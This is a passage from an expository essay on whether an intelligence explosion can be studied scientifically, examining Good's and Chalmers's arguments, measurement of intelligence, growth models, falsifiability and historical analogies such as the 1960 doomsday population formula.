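# Can an intelligence explosion be studied scientifically?

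## What is an intelligence explosion, and what data are missing?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI research so much that years of progress happen within months or less. It would work through a feedback loop in which AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then give more help, and each round goes faster or further than the one before. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether or not humans still take part. Many writers call the break in history that might follow "the singularity".

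Nobody has observed a complete intelligence explosion, and people who have studied the idea closely disagree about how seriously to take it. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), in which a large group of authors, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, urge heads of government to prepare for one. They describe their evidence as preliminary. The philosopher David Thorstad finds the case thin. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he recommends very low credence in the hypothesis until its advocates produce much better evidence. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about method, because the ordinary ways of learning about a process (past cases, trials, frequencies) are unavailable or nearly so.

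### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in an article that some later authors cite as Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The core of it takes three sentences and uses no data. As premises and conclusion it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
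2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those better machines could design better ones in their turn.
5. So machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind, in an "intelligence explosion".

Good did not state step 4 explicitly, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback loop, treats it as implicit in his text. The argument fails without this step because a single improved machine is not an intelligence explosion.

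In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies the missing reasoning. A machine that is better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that humans could design. If humans built the first machine, its own design is within human ability, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. This is a decent argument that improvement can continue, but it leaves open how large each improvement is and how long each one takes, and an explosion depends on both. Good nevertheless wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

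### Vinge and Chalmers restate it

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, introduced the word "singularity" in 1983 and spread it with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He quotes Good in the essay but focuses more on the break with human history than on the mechanism behind it. The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in a conversation about ever faster technical progress. Vinge thinks von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, in his view, the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, with the end of the human era shortly after.

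The word "singularity" has several meanings. In a loose sense, it refers to any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a strict sense, taken from mathematics, speed and intelligence become infinite at a definite date. Chalmers uses a moderate sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, where machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines. This sense doesn't require speed or intelligence to become infinite.

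Chalmers's restatement of the argument is the most careful one in the philosophical literature. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after; and if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. The time limits are generous, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise has the exception "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

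The third premise is Good's argument again. Chalmers points out that it assumes an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. He says the thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but their intelligence never rises more than about 21% above that of the first machine's maker.

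So whether an explosion follows is a question about the size of a returns parameter, and Good's logic cannot supply the number.

### A quantity, its growth and a discontinuity

Thorstad breaks the singularity hypothesis into three components, following the overview by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses*. The components are a quantity, a prediction that its growth will accelerate, and a prediction that the accelerating growth will end in a discontinuity in human history. In the version that descends from Good, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents.

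The scheme is useful because each component needs its own evidence. The quantity needs a unit, and showing that its growth accelerates requires a long enough series of measurements in that unit. Claiming a discontinuity requires saying how much growth is enough. Advocates are fairly definite about this, and Thorstad finds that most of them expect machines several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. But "a thousand times more intelligent" has a meaning only if intelligence comes in units that can be multiplied, and it is far from clear that it does.

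### Intelligence has no agreed unit

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter starts from computing power, which has units. He distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level. One can happen without the other. If engineers ran a society of software minds and its simulated world a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. People outside would see everything happen sooner, but no inhabitant would be more intelligent.

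The distinction between speed and intelligence is less clear if only the mind speeds up. A chess program with more time per move searches further and usually plays better, so speed improves decisions. Hutter accepts this but doubts that speed is all there is to intelligence. He observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, even if nobody can say exactly why.

Hutter counts more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the literature. He favours one that he developed with a colleague, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they turned into a formal measure between zero and one. Because this measure has a maximum, it seems to rule out an explosion, but rescaling it can let the values grow without limit. For example, suppose a chess program's score is I, with 1 for perfect play, and we report 1/(1 − I) instead. Programs at 0.9, 0.99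 and 0.999 then score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score approaches infinity as play approaches perfection, although the programs play exactly as before. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess, but he gives no general rule for choosing a scale, and neither does anyone else.

The choice of scale also changes how growth looks in real measurements. Researchers often rate chess programs in Elo points, a logarithmic measure of a player's strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess programs improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but that the same history looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled measure on which it fails.

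He also suggests avoiding part of the problem by replacing general intelligence in the argument with two capacities that rise together. The first improves the ability to create systems with more of that same capacity, and the second is one that people care about. For example, the first might be programming ability and the second some kind of scientific reasoning. This version is closer to what researchers can test, but it depends on the correlation between the two capacities, which might not hold among machines even if it holds among humans.

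In practice, researchers use substitutes for a unit of intelligence. A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the ECI, and the AI company Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. The time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Both are real measurements that can be used to plot trends, but neither measures intelligence as Good meant it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cautions that the time horizon in particular could rise to infinity if a system did the benchmark's kinds of task with perfect reliability, while still lacking abilities that the benchmark didn't test.

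### Three kinds of growth

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added per year, from relative growth, the percentage added per year. Exponential growth adds more each year, but its percentage rate stays constant. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises. Finite-time growth is the extreme case, in which the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

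The table shows one invented example of each. All three start at 1 and grow by 25% in the first year.

| Year | Exponential: 25% every year | Superexponential: 25%, then 35%, 45% and so on | Finite-time: 5 ÷ (5 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 3.79 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 6.26 | no finite value |

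At year 3, the superexponential and finite-time curves differ by about 2%, well within the error of most measurements of AI capability. By year 5, the finite-time curve has reached infinity, while the superexponential curve is still finite.

The finite-time curve follows from a simple argument about computers that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles for every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

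Chalmers and Hutter both expect the laws of physics to prevent growth from reaching infinity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the predicted date of the infinity as a sign that the model must break down before then. That work also attributes the infinity to the shrinking generation time, which is the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. If training and testing a new system always takes some minimum time, growth can still be superexponential but can never reach infinity by a definite date.

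Expected growth depends heavily on which of these curves one chooses. Thorstad calculates that a quantity doubling every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a finite-time model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion about evidence comes from treating the following as one claim:

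- AI speeds up AI research.
- The speed-up sustains itself, because each improvement in AI brings about further improvements without a matching increase in human effort or other inputs.
- Progress runs away to superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond the best humans.

The first is the modest one, and current evidence is mostly about it. For instance, Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026. This figure measures how much of the work AI now does. A laboratory could automate a large part of its work, double its pace, and stay at that pace permanently if each new model is better but doesn't make the laboratory any faster.

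A permanent speed-up of that sort could still be harmful. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a tenfold acceleration that leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged, so that each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. This counts as an intelligence explosion by the common definition, years of progress within months, but not by Good's. People who disagree about whether an explosion has begun sometimes disagree only about the definition.

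The second claim is that each round of improvements is large enough to produce the next, even as the remaining problems get harder. The third is that this process does not stall before it has gone far past human ability. It could stall earlier if it ran short of training data or reached the limits of current chips or of neural networks as a method. A self-sustaining process could therefore produce rapid progress and then a plateau, and its early stages would look much like the start of something larger. For this reason, evidence for the first claim is only weak evidence for the third, but it still counts because the third cannot come true by this route unless the first does.

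### What is missing

Four kinds of data are missing: a completed intelligence explosion, a population of similar cases, a controlled comparison, and public data on the part of the process already under way.

No intelligence explosion has run to completion, so nobody can check a model of the whole process against a real case. At best, researchers have data from the early part of the curve, but the interesting parameters, such as the level at which intelligence stops growing, can be estimated only later. Even a completed explosion might be hard to interpret. Hutter argues that the activity of a society of accelerating machines might eventually look like noise to outsiders, who could then no longer connect it with intelligence.

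If there were many similar cases, researchers could calculate a base rate. An insurer can price fire insurance without understanding the chemistry of fire because it can calculate how often houses have burned. For an intelligence explosion, someone first has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which it supposedly belongs. Candidates include the Industrial Revolution and ordinary new technologies that grew quickly and then levelled off. The estimate depends heavily on this choice, and the data don't show which class is the right one.

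The obvious controlled experiment is to take two AI companies with equal staff, computing power and ideas, and deny one of them AI help for several years. But no company would agree to go without AI, and the two would also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Researchers can run smaller trials that measure uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise the output or speed of an individual or a laboratory, by giving the tools for some tasks and withholding them for others. These trials can test whether AI speeds up research, but not whether the speed-up would lead to further speed-ups over many generations of models, which is why some critics use the word "pseudoscience".

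The lack of public data is a different sort of problem, because a law or a company's own decision could fix it. A handful of AI companies hold the relevant facts and choose what to release. GovAI wants governments to place auditors inside these companies and require them to report how much of their research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, how research spending is divided, and how AI systems are used in high-stakes research decisions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* would add generation times, especially for the two main stages of training, because the growth models depend on them. Without generation times, outsiders who are told that AI does a quarter of a company's research still can't tell whether its next model will arrive sooner.

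## Can the hypothesis be tested, or is it pseudoscience?

People who call the intelligence explosion pseudoscience mean that nothing could ever show its advocates to be wrong. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and many scientists treat this as a minimum requirement for a scientific hypothesis. Only some versions of the intelligence explosion hypothesis meet this requirement, so the charge is fair against some advocates but not all.

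### A dispute about legitimacy

The computer scientist Amnon Eden gives a useful but not neutral account of the dispute in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). He was the lead editor of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume of essays for and against the idea, and he wants policymakers to take the subject seriously. He reports that critics dismissed the subject as speculative, empirically unsound and even pseudo-scientific. He finds it unusual that they attacked the debate itself and not just the claims made in it. For example, one American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" after they voiced concern about AI. Thorstad recalls an expert panel that singled out the singularity hypothesis for criticism.

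Eden concedes that by 2009 he and his colleagues had found many valid objections, but they couldn't tell which claims the objections were about. Accounts of the singularity differed on whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human, whether it would arrive in a single event or over a long period, and whether something similar had happened before. The editors therefore invited advocates and critics to write for the same book and printed a short rebuttal after most of the essays.

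Some of the criticism does not address the hypothesis itself. Eden complains that critics often attack the plot of *The Terminator*, in which hostile robots hunt people, although nearly all serious authors reject that scenario. Other critics treat the singularity as religion in disguise. The religion scholar Robert Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces beliefs about transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. He may be right about why such beliefs are popular, but a belief's origins are little evidence of whether it is true; Kepler, for example, found the laws of planetary motion while looking for divine harmony.

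Eden and colleagues, who edited a book of essays on the hypothesis, wrote that scientists should not accept any version of it until someone had restated it as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They asked their contributors what the empirical content of the hypothesis was and how anyone could refute it. On their web page about the book, Eden, Moor and colleagues promise that the essays answer such questions, but the editors' own overview does not answer them. It defines a singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity, and uses that definition to decide whether a manuscript is about a singularity. This is a reasonable way to choose essays for a book, but it doesn't specify what evidence to look for.

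### No date, no unit, no refuting observation

Advocates have often predicted when an intelligence explosion will happen, but the hypothesis doesn't depend on their dates. In a chapter of the volume by Eden and colleagues, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello list the forecasts by Good and Vinge, along with 2021 from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and 2030 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 passed without an intelligence explosion, and the hypothesis still has advocates. Chalmers allows centuries for one to happen. If advocates can always choose a later date, the hypothesis in practice has no date by which it must come true.

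The hypothesis is even harder to test because intelligence has no unit of measurement, so researchers cannot show that a machine is less intelligent than the hypothesis predicted.

It is also hard to get advocates to name an observation that would count against the hypothesis. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, one reader writes that a prediction several decades ahead with no clear milestones is equivalent to a wild guess. Another reader answers with a list of milestones, including programs that fix bugs, software that understands questions in ordinary language, and systems that learn chess without being taught the rules. This reader argues that if AI with general abilities is near, its components should appear first. But a further reply points out that a self-improving AI might start without any language ability and add it later, so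 a lack of progress on language would be only weak evidence against such an AI being near.

Each of these remarks is reasonable, but together they let an advocate treat a milestone's arrival as evidence for the hypothesis and its absence as almost no evidence against it.

### Is the belief a matter of faith?

Bringsjord and colleagues go further and argue that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning that people hold it on faith. They compare it with belief in miracles such as the Resurrection. Both concern events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, and the authors recognise only three kinds of basis for believing in such an event:

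- **Rationalism**: a logically valid argument whose premises are each at least probable.
- **Empiricism**: direct perception of the event or of the beings involved, perhaps extended by valid argument.
- **Fideism**: belief despite little or no evidence.

Nobody has observed a superintelligent machine, so the hypothesis can't be supported by observation. That leaves Good's argument, in Chalmers's three-premise version. Bringsjord and his co-authors accept that the argument is valid and allow a full century for its conclusion to come true, but they deny that the premises are even probable.

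They challenge the first premise, that there will be human-level AI, by observing that the human mind might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. They also point out that in 2012 no machine could reliably write a program to compute a simple function from its mathematical description, although beginners' courses set such exercises. Finally, they argue that people who think machines above the human level are probable should be able to explain what those machines could compute that humans can't. They searched the advocates' writings for an explanation and found none. They conclude that the believers are fideists, but stress that this doesn't make the belief false.

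The point about programming no longer holds, since AI systems now write working programs from plain descriptions. Vinge, in a reply printed after the chapter, already suspected that 2012 computers could do the task. Still, the chapter presents the point as evidence against the first premise, and so treats that premise as something observations can test. Later observations weakened the objection. They bear only on the first premise, because a machine that programs well might still be unable to start a long series of ever better machines.

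The possibility that the human mind has powers no computer could match is a weak objection. The futurist Michael Anissimov replies that there is little reason to believe in such powers, and the mere possibility shows only that the premise, like almost every prediction about technology, is uncertain.

In another respect, the three authors ask too little of the advocates. Suppose each of the three premises has a 60% probability, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all three are true is then only about 22%. A valid argument from probable premises can have an improbable conclusion, so an advocate who met this standard would not have shown that an explosion is likely.

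The chapter's best point is the demand to say what superintelligence would add. Vinge's answer is to imagine a machine that passes the Turing test, by conversing as well as a human, and then run it much faster. He calls this "weak superhumanity". The criterion is definite, but it covers only speed, and Vinge expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more.

### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

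Vinge also objects to the standard itself. Pure reasoning isn't much use outside mathematics, he says, and decisive experiments are rarely possible for future technology. He thinks planners should instead consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks of each. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, had already treated the singularity as one of several scenarios, and the most likely of those that were not disasters. This scenario required exponential growth in hardware to continue long enough to produce successors to humanity. If hardware stopped improving, that would be evidence against the scenario, though it wouldn't refute it.

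A different reply appears in *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon, Intelligence Explosion*, an online discussion of Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter before its publication in the 2012 volume, where it opens the case for an intelligence explosion. The discussion argues that uncertainty is no excuse for declining to predict, because people still have to decide whether to fund AI safety research or to encourage whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software. Those decisions will have consequences, just as climate policy does even when the climate forecast is uncertain.

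The argument from high stakes is right about decisions, but it doesn't supply any evidence. The same reasoning would apply to any imaginable catastrophe. A reader of *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* makes this complaint by comparing the subject to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous but very improbable return. In the same collection, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker says that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and recalls the domed cities and jet-pack commuting that people imagined when he was a child. An argument from high stakes therefore first needs some evidence that distinguishes an intelligence explosion from futures that are merely imaginable.

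It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the advocates, as Thorstad does, because they make the more specific and dramatic claim. The collection more or less accepts this in its reply to the complaint that there is too much theory and too little evidence, conceding that the existing papers are old and incomplete and that the works then in preparation would not be enough either. But an unmet burden of proof justifies giving an explosion a low probability, not calling it impossible. The computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, also in the collection, says that an explosion of machine intelligence "will never happen", which is a strong claim that needs evidence too.

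### Which versions could be refuted?

Critics sometimes say both that the hypothesis is untestable and that the evidence contradicts it, but both can't be true of the same version. When Thorstad calls its growth assumptions scientifically implausible, he treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that is probably false.

The least specific version of the hypothesis is that "an intelligence explosion will happen some day". An explosion would confirm this, but no amount of waiting could refute it. Conversely, a single explosion would refute Hawkins's claim that one will "never" happen, but no amount of waiting could confirm it.

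A deadline makes a prediction easier to test, but often not easy enough. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states that there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. If the decade ends without such AI, the statement could still have been correct, because things with a serious chance of happening often don't happen. To test it, someone would have to replace "serious" with a number and then score many similar forecasts together. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that rapid development cannot be ruled out, which is even harder to disprove.

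A stated precondition is more useful. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay by Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, gives only one, that a general AI must become smart enough to understand its own design. Researchers could test for this by planting a flaw in a system's design and asking the system to find it and predict the effect of fixing it. But a system could pass and still improve itself only slightly, so passing would not establish that an explosion was coming.

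Fully refutable versions of the hypothesis aren't hard to write. In the three below, "software efficiency" means how little computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of AI performance.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Full automation of an AI company's research would at least double the pace of its software progress within a year, with no extra computing power. | A company automates all its research, keeps its computing power constant, and a year later its pace is less than double. |
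| After full automation, with computing power constant, each of the next four doublings of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. | One of the four takes as long as the doubling before it, or longer. |
| Before 2040, some period of twelve months will bring as much AI progress as ten years at the 2026 pace. | 2040 begins, and no twelve-month period has raised an agreed capabilities index by ten times its rise in 2026. |

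One of these claims could be true and another false, since a company could double its pace once and get no faster after that. Only the claim that each doubling takes less time than the last tests whether the speed-up sustains itself. Even if that claim were true, four doublings would be only a sixteenfold gain, which is far from proof of a runaway to superintelligence.

All three leave room for evasion unless people settle the criteria in advance. Suppose a company's pace rises by only half after it hands its research to AI. An advocate could say that the company was never fully automated because it still had ten human managers. Critics can likewise make their scepticism unfalsifiable by downgrading every AI achievement. Eden describes how people once regarded expert chess and the quiz game *Jeopardy!* as serious challenges for AI, then downgraded them once computers had won.

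The two claims about full automation are falsifiable, but nobody can test them until a company has automated all its research, and by then an explosion might already have begun. Weaker claims about partial automation could be tested sooner, using thresholds that companies measure internally.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge's account of the singularity implies that part of the subject may be untestable. In a version of his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, he describes science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations soon ended in the unknowable, because predicting exactly what a far more intelligent being would do requires being about as intelligent as that being. Eden and colleagues compare this limit to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond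 which nobody outside can observe anything.

Taken literally, Vinge's wall would make claims about the aftermath impossible to refute, but it would also leave advocates with no grounds for making them. Someone who believes that the aftermath is unknowable can't also promise the end of disease or warn of human extinction. Vinge himself was inconsistent on this point when he predicted the end of the human era.

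The usual reply is that people can know the general character of an outcome without knowing its details. An amateur playing chess against a world champion can predict that the champion will win, but not which moves the champion will make, since an amateur who could do that would play just as well. Similarly, astronomers can't see inside a black hole but can work out its mass from the orbits of nearby stars.

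The reply is correct, but it depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. The amateur expects to lose because the champion is trying to win and both know what counts as winning. If the champion were trying to lose, or to make a pretty pattern on the board, the same difference in skill would lead to a different result. Predictions about a superintelligence therefore need either an assumption about its goals or a constraint that applies whatever its goals are, such as the speed of light.

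More importantly, Vinge's wall hides only what comes after superhuman intelligence arrives. Before then, people can still measure how much research AI does and whether progress is getting faster. The claims in the table are about measurable rates of progress, so people can test them without understanding a superintelligent mind. Vinge's forecast of when superhuman intelligence will arrive can also be checked without seeing past the wall.

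### Other sciences of events that nobody can stage

The fact that nobody can stage an intelligence explosion doesn't by itself make the hypothesis unscientific. Nobody can stage the Big Bang either, and cosmology is a science because cosmologists can test their theories against the traces the event left. In 1948 physicists predicted that a hot early universe would have left faint radiation all over the sky, and radio astronomers found it in the 1960s. Cosmologists can also use nuclear reaction rates from the laboratory to calculate how much helium the early universe should have produced, then compare the result with the amount observed. A future intelligence explosion has left no traces, so researchers can't test theories about it this way.

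Climate projection is a closer comparison because it also concerns the future. Eden compares the controversy over AI to public disputes about climate change, in which experts agree more than the public thinks, but forecasts about AI have weaker support. Climate scientists agree largely because they share well-tested physics, such as the conservation of energy and the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which physicists measured in the nineteenth century. They can also check their models against smaller events. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, modellers forecast about half a degree Celsius of global cooling, and roughly that much followed. AI experts who agree about when human-level AI will arrive share an opinion, but they have no comparable physics to base it on.

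Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, but researchers can study parts of the hypothesis. It holds that soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the ground. Researchers can study these steps separately, by measuring how much light soot absorbs and by watching smoke from large fires. In 1991 the astronomer Carl Sagan and others warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to disrupt the climate far away. Most of it stayed low, and the effects were regional. This was evidence against the assumption about how high smoke from such fires rises, but not against the physics of soot and sunlight. An intelligence explosion also has steps that researchers could study separately, but they don't have a theory for combining them that is as reliable as the one for nuclear winter.

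Research on an intelligence explosion may most closely resemble exploratory engineering, the detailed design of systems that nobody can build yet but that known science seems to allow. The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, coined the term. Exploratory engineers rely on calculation, simulation and peer review because they can't test the finished product. Critics object that a design can be consistent with physics and still provide no evidence that anyone could build it. Defenders reply that there are so many possible routes to a working device that at least one should succeed, but this claim is hard to check.

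Still, an exploratory engineer can do calculations that might show a design is impossible. For example, someone designing a space elevator, a cable from the ground into orbit, can calculate how strong the cable must be and compare the answer with the strength of known materials. No one can do the equivalent calculation for an intelligence explosion, because there is no tested equation for how much a given gain in machine intelligence would speed up the next gain. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* acknowledges that AI research doesn't yet offer a precise theory of how systems acquire cognitive capabilities, and it uses research on human expertise instead.

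Trends in technology are a poor replacement for such a theory. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is not on a par with the laws of thermodynamics, a comparison Eden and colleagues asked their contributors to consider. Scientists have tested the conservation of energy independently in engines, living cells and chemical reactions. Moore's law summarises what one industry achieved while it kept investing, and the doubling could stop tomorrow without contradicting any physics. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration", using coal consumption to measure progress. His formulas put the great transition at about 2025, a date that has now passed. Eden and colleagues find his date remarkably close to modern forecasts, but Adams had no way to test his law independently of the history that had suggested it.

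There is no independently tested law for extrapolating from even a good experiment. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the atmosphere by the same physics as in the laboratory, so climate scientists can use laboratory measurements to make projections for the whole planet. If researchers found that one generation of AI had made the next one arrive twice as fast, they would have no comparable reason to expect the same from the generation after that.

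## What can history and analogy show?

Since no intelligence explosion has happened, researchers look for past events that resemble one. They have used the growth of the world's population and economy, the evolution of the human brain, the accelerating pace of invention, and the progress of science. Each comparison depends on a similarity between the past case and AI research. The comparison is weak if there are few past cases, or if some difference matters more than the similarity.

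### The doomsday formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula that predicted world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that most animals multiply more slowly when crowded because they compete for food, whereas humans can communicate and work together. More people might then mean better technology, and so even faster growth.

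In symbols, they assumed dN/dt = aN^(1 + B), where N is the population and a and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises with the population, and the curve is a hyperbola, a form of finite-time growth. They fitted the hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

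The term in brackets is the number of years left until doomsday. In 1960 there were 66.87 years left, and 66.87 to the power 0.99 is 64.1, so the formula gives 179 billion ÷ 64.1, or about 2.8 billion people. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
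|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

For decades the formula did well on data its inventors had never seen. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled a note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. By 2020 the formula's prediction was more than three times too high. In October 2026 Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the doomsday date was a month away and the population was still finite.

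The growth rate departed from the formula before the total population did. World population growth peaked at slightly over 2% a year in the late 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994, when the formula implied 3%. The total still matched in 1994 only because the population had earlier exceeded the formula's figures.

The formula failed because of the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as a country develops and birth rates fall later. For most of history, better farming fed more children, and more people produced more inventions. Once parents had higher incomes, schooling and contraception, they chose smaller families, and better technology no longer made the population grow faster. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) treats this as when the feedback loop between population and technology ended.

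The model's good fit to two thousand years of data did not make its forecast reliable, because nearly all the data came from before the demographic transition. Demographers had already described that transition in Europe by 1960, but nobody could have detected it from world population totals alone. The three researchers did make their forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and they used it to argue for birth control.

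A close fit also means little unless someone specifies how the errors behave. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* explains that "population equals this curve plus an error" is otherwise an empty claim. Any curve would fit, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, because the error could account for any gap between the curve and the data.

### One accelerating economy, or several steady ones?

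In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a more careful version of the hyperbola to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, and his model includes random shocks, such as an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. In the fitted model, the median year in which world product reaches infinity is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

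Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and might either surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse, though he doesn't believe output will become infinite. The tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and there is reason to doubt that. A plain hyperbola with his B and an end date of 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but by his own figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth averaged only about 3.7% a year. His full model allows for shocks, so this slower growth is weaker evidence against it than against the simple curve.

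Roodman's best argument is theoretical. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so doubling the workforce, the capital and the stock of ideas should more than double output. Economists can therefore explain accelerating growth more easily than they can explain why American output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9% to 0.7%. Roodman argues that without a good theory of steady growth, nobody can rule out that the last two centuries were a temporary departure from the curve. That seems right, but it is an argument from ignorance and gives no reason to prefer 2047 to any other date.

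In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead divides two million years of world product into three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth rate was about a hundred times the previous one's. If the pattern continues, a fourth period might begin within a century. The world economy now doubles in fifteen to twenty years, so a hundredfold speed-up would make it double in about two months.

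Three modes give only two transitions, and those two were not alike. In Hanson's fit, farming replaced hunting, whereas industry complemented farming and produced a smoother change. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes him making his conclusion conditional on taking the model seriously and on a new transition resembling the old ones. The conclusion depends mostly on the second condition. If the next speed-up were tenfold instead of a hundredfold, the economy would take at least a year and a half to double, and two past transitions are too few to rule out a tenfold speed-up.

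The analogy also concerns the wrong quantity, economic output rather than intelligence. Farmers and factory owners increased output while human brains stayed much the same, so neither transition shows what happens when the researchers themselves improve. An economy might double every two months without containing any machine more intelligent than a person.

The two models are an example of the identification problem, in which the same data fit several explanations and so can't show which is correct. The farming and industrial revolutions are slight deviations from a straight line in Roodman's graph but the main events in Hanson's model. People who accept Roodman's hyperbola should expect growth to speed up gradually and continuously, while those who accept Hanson's modes should expect steady growth and then a jump with little warning. Two centuries of steady growth in rich countries fit the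 modes better, but they also fit the view that no further jump is coming.

### The evolution of the human brain

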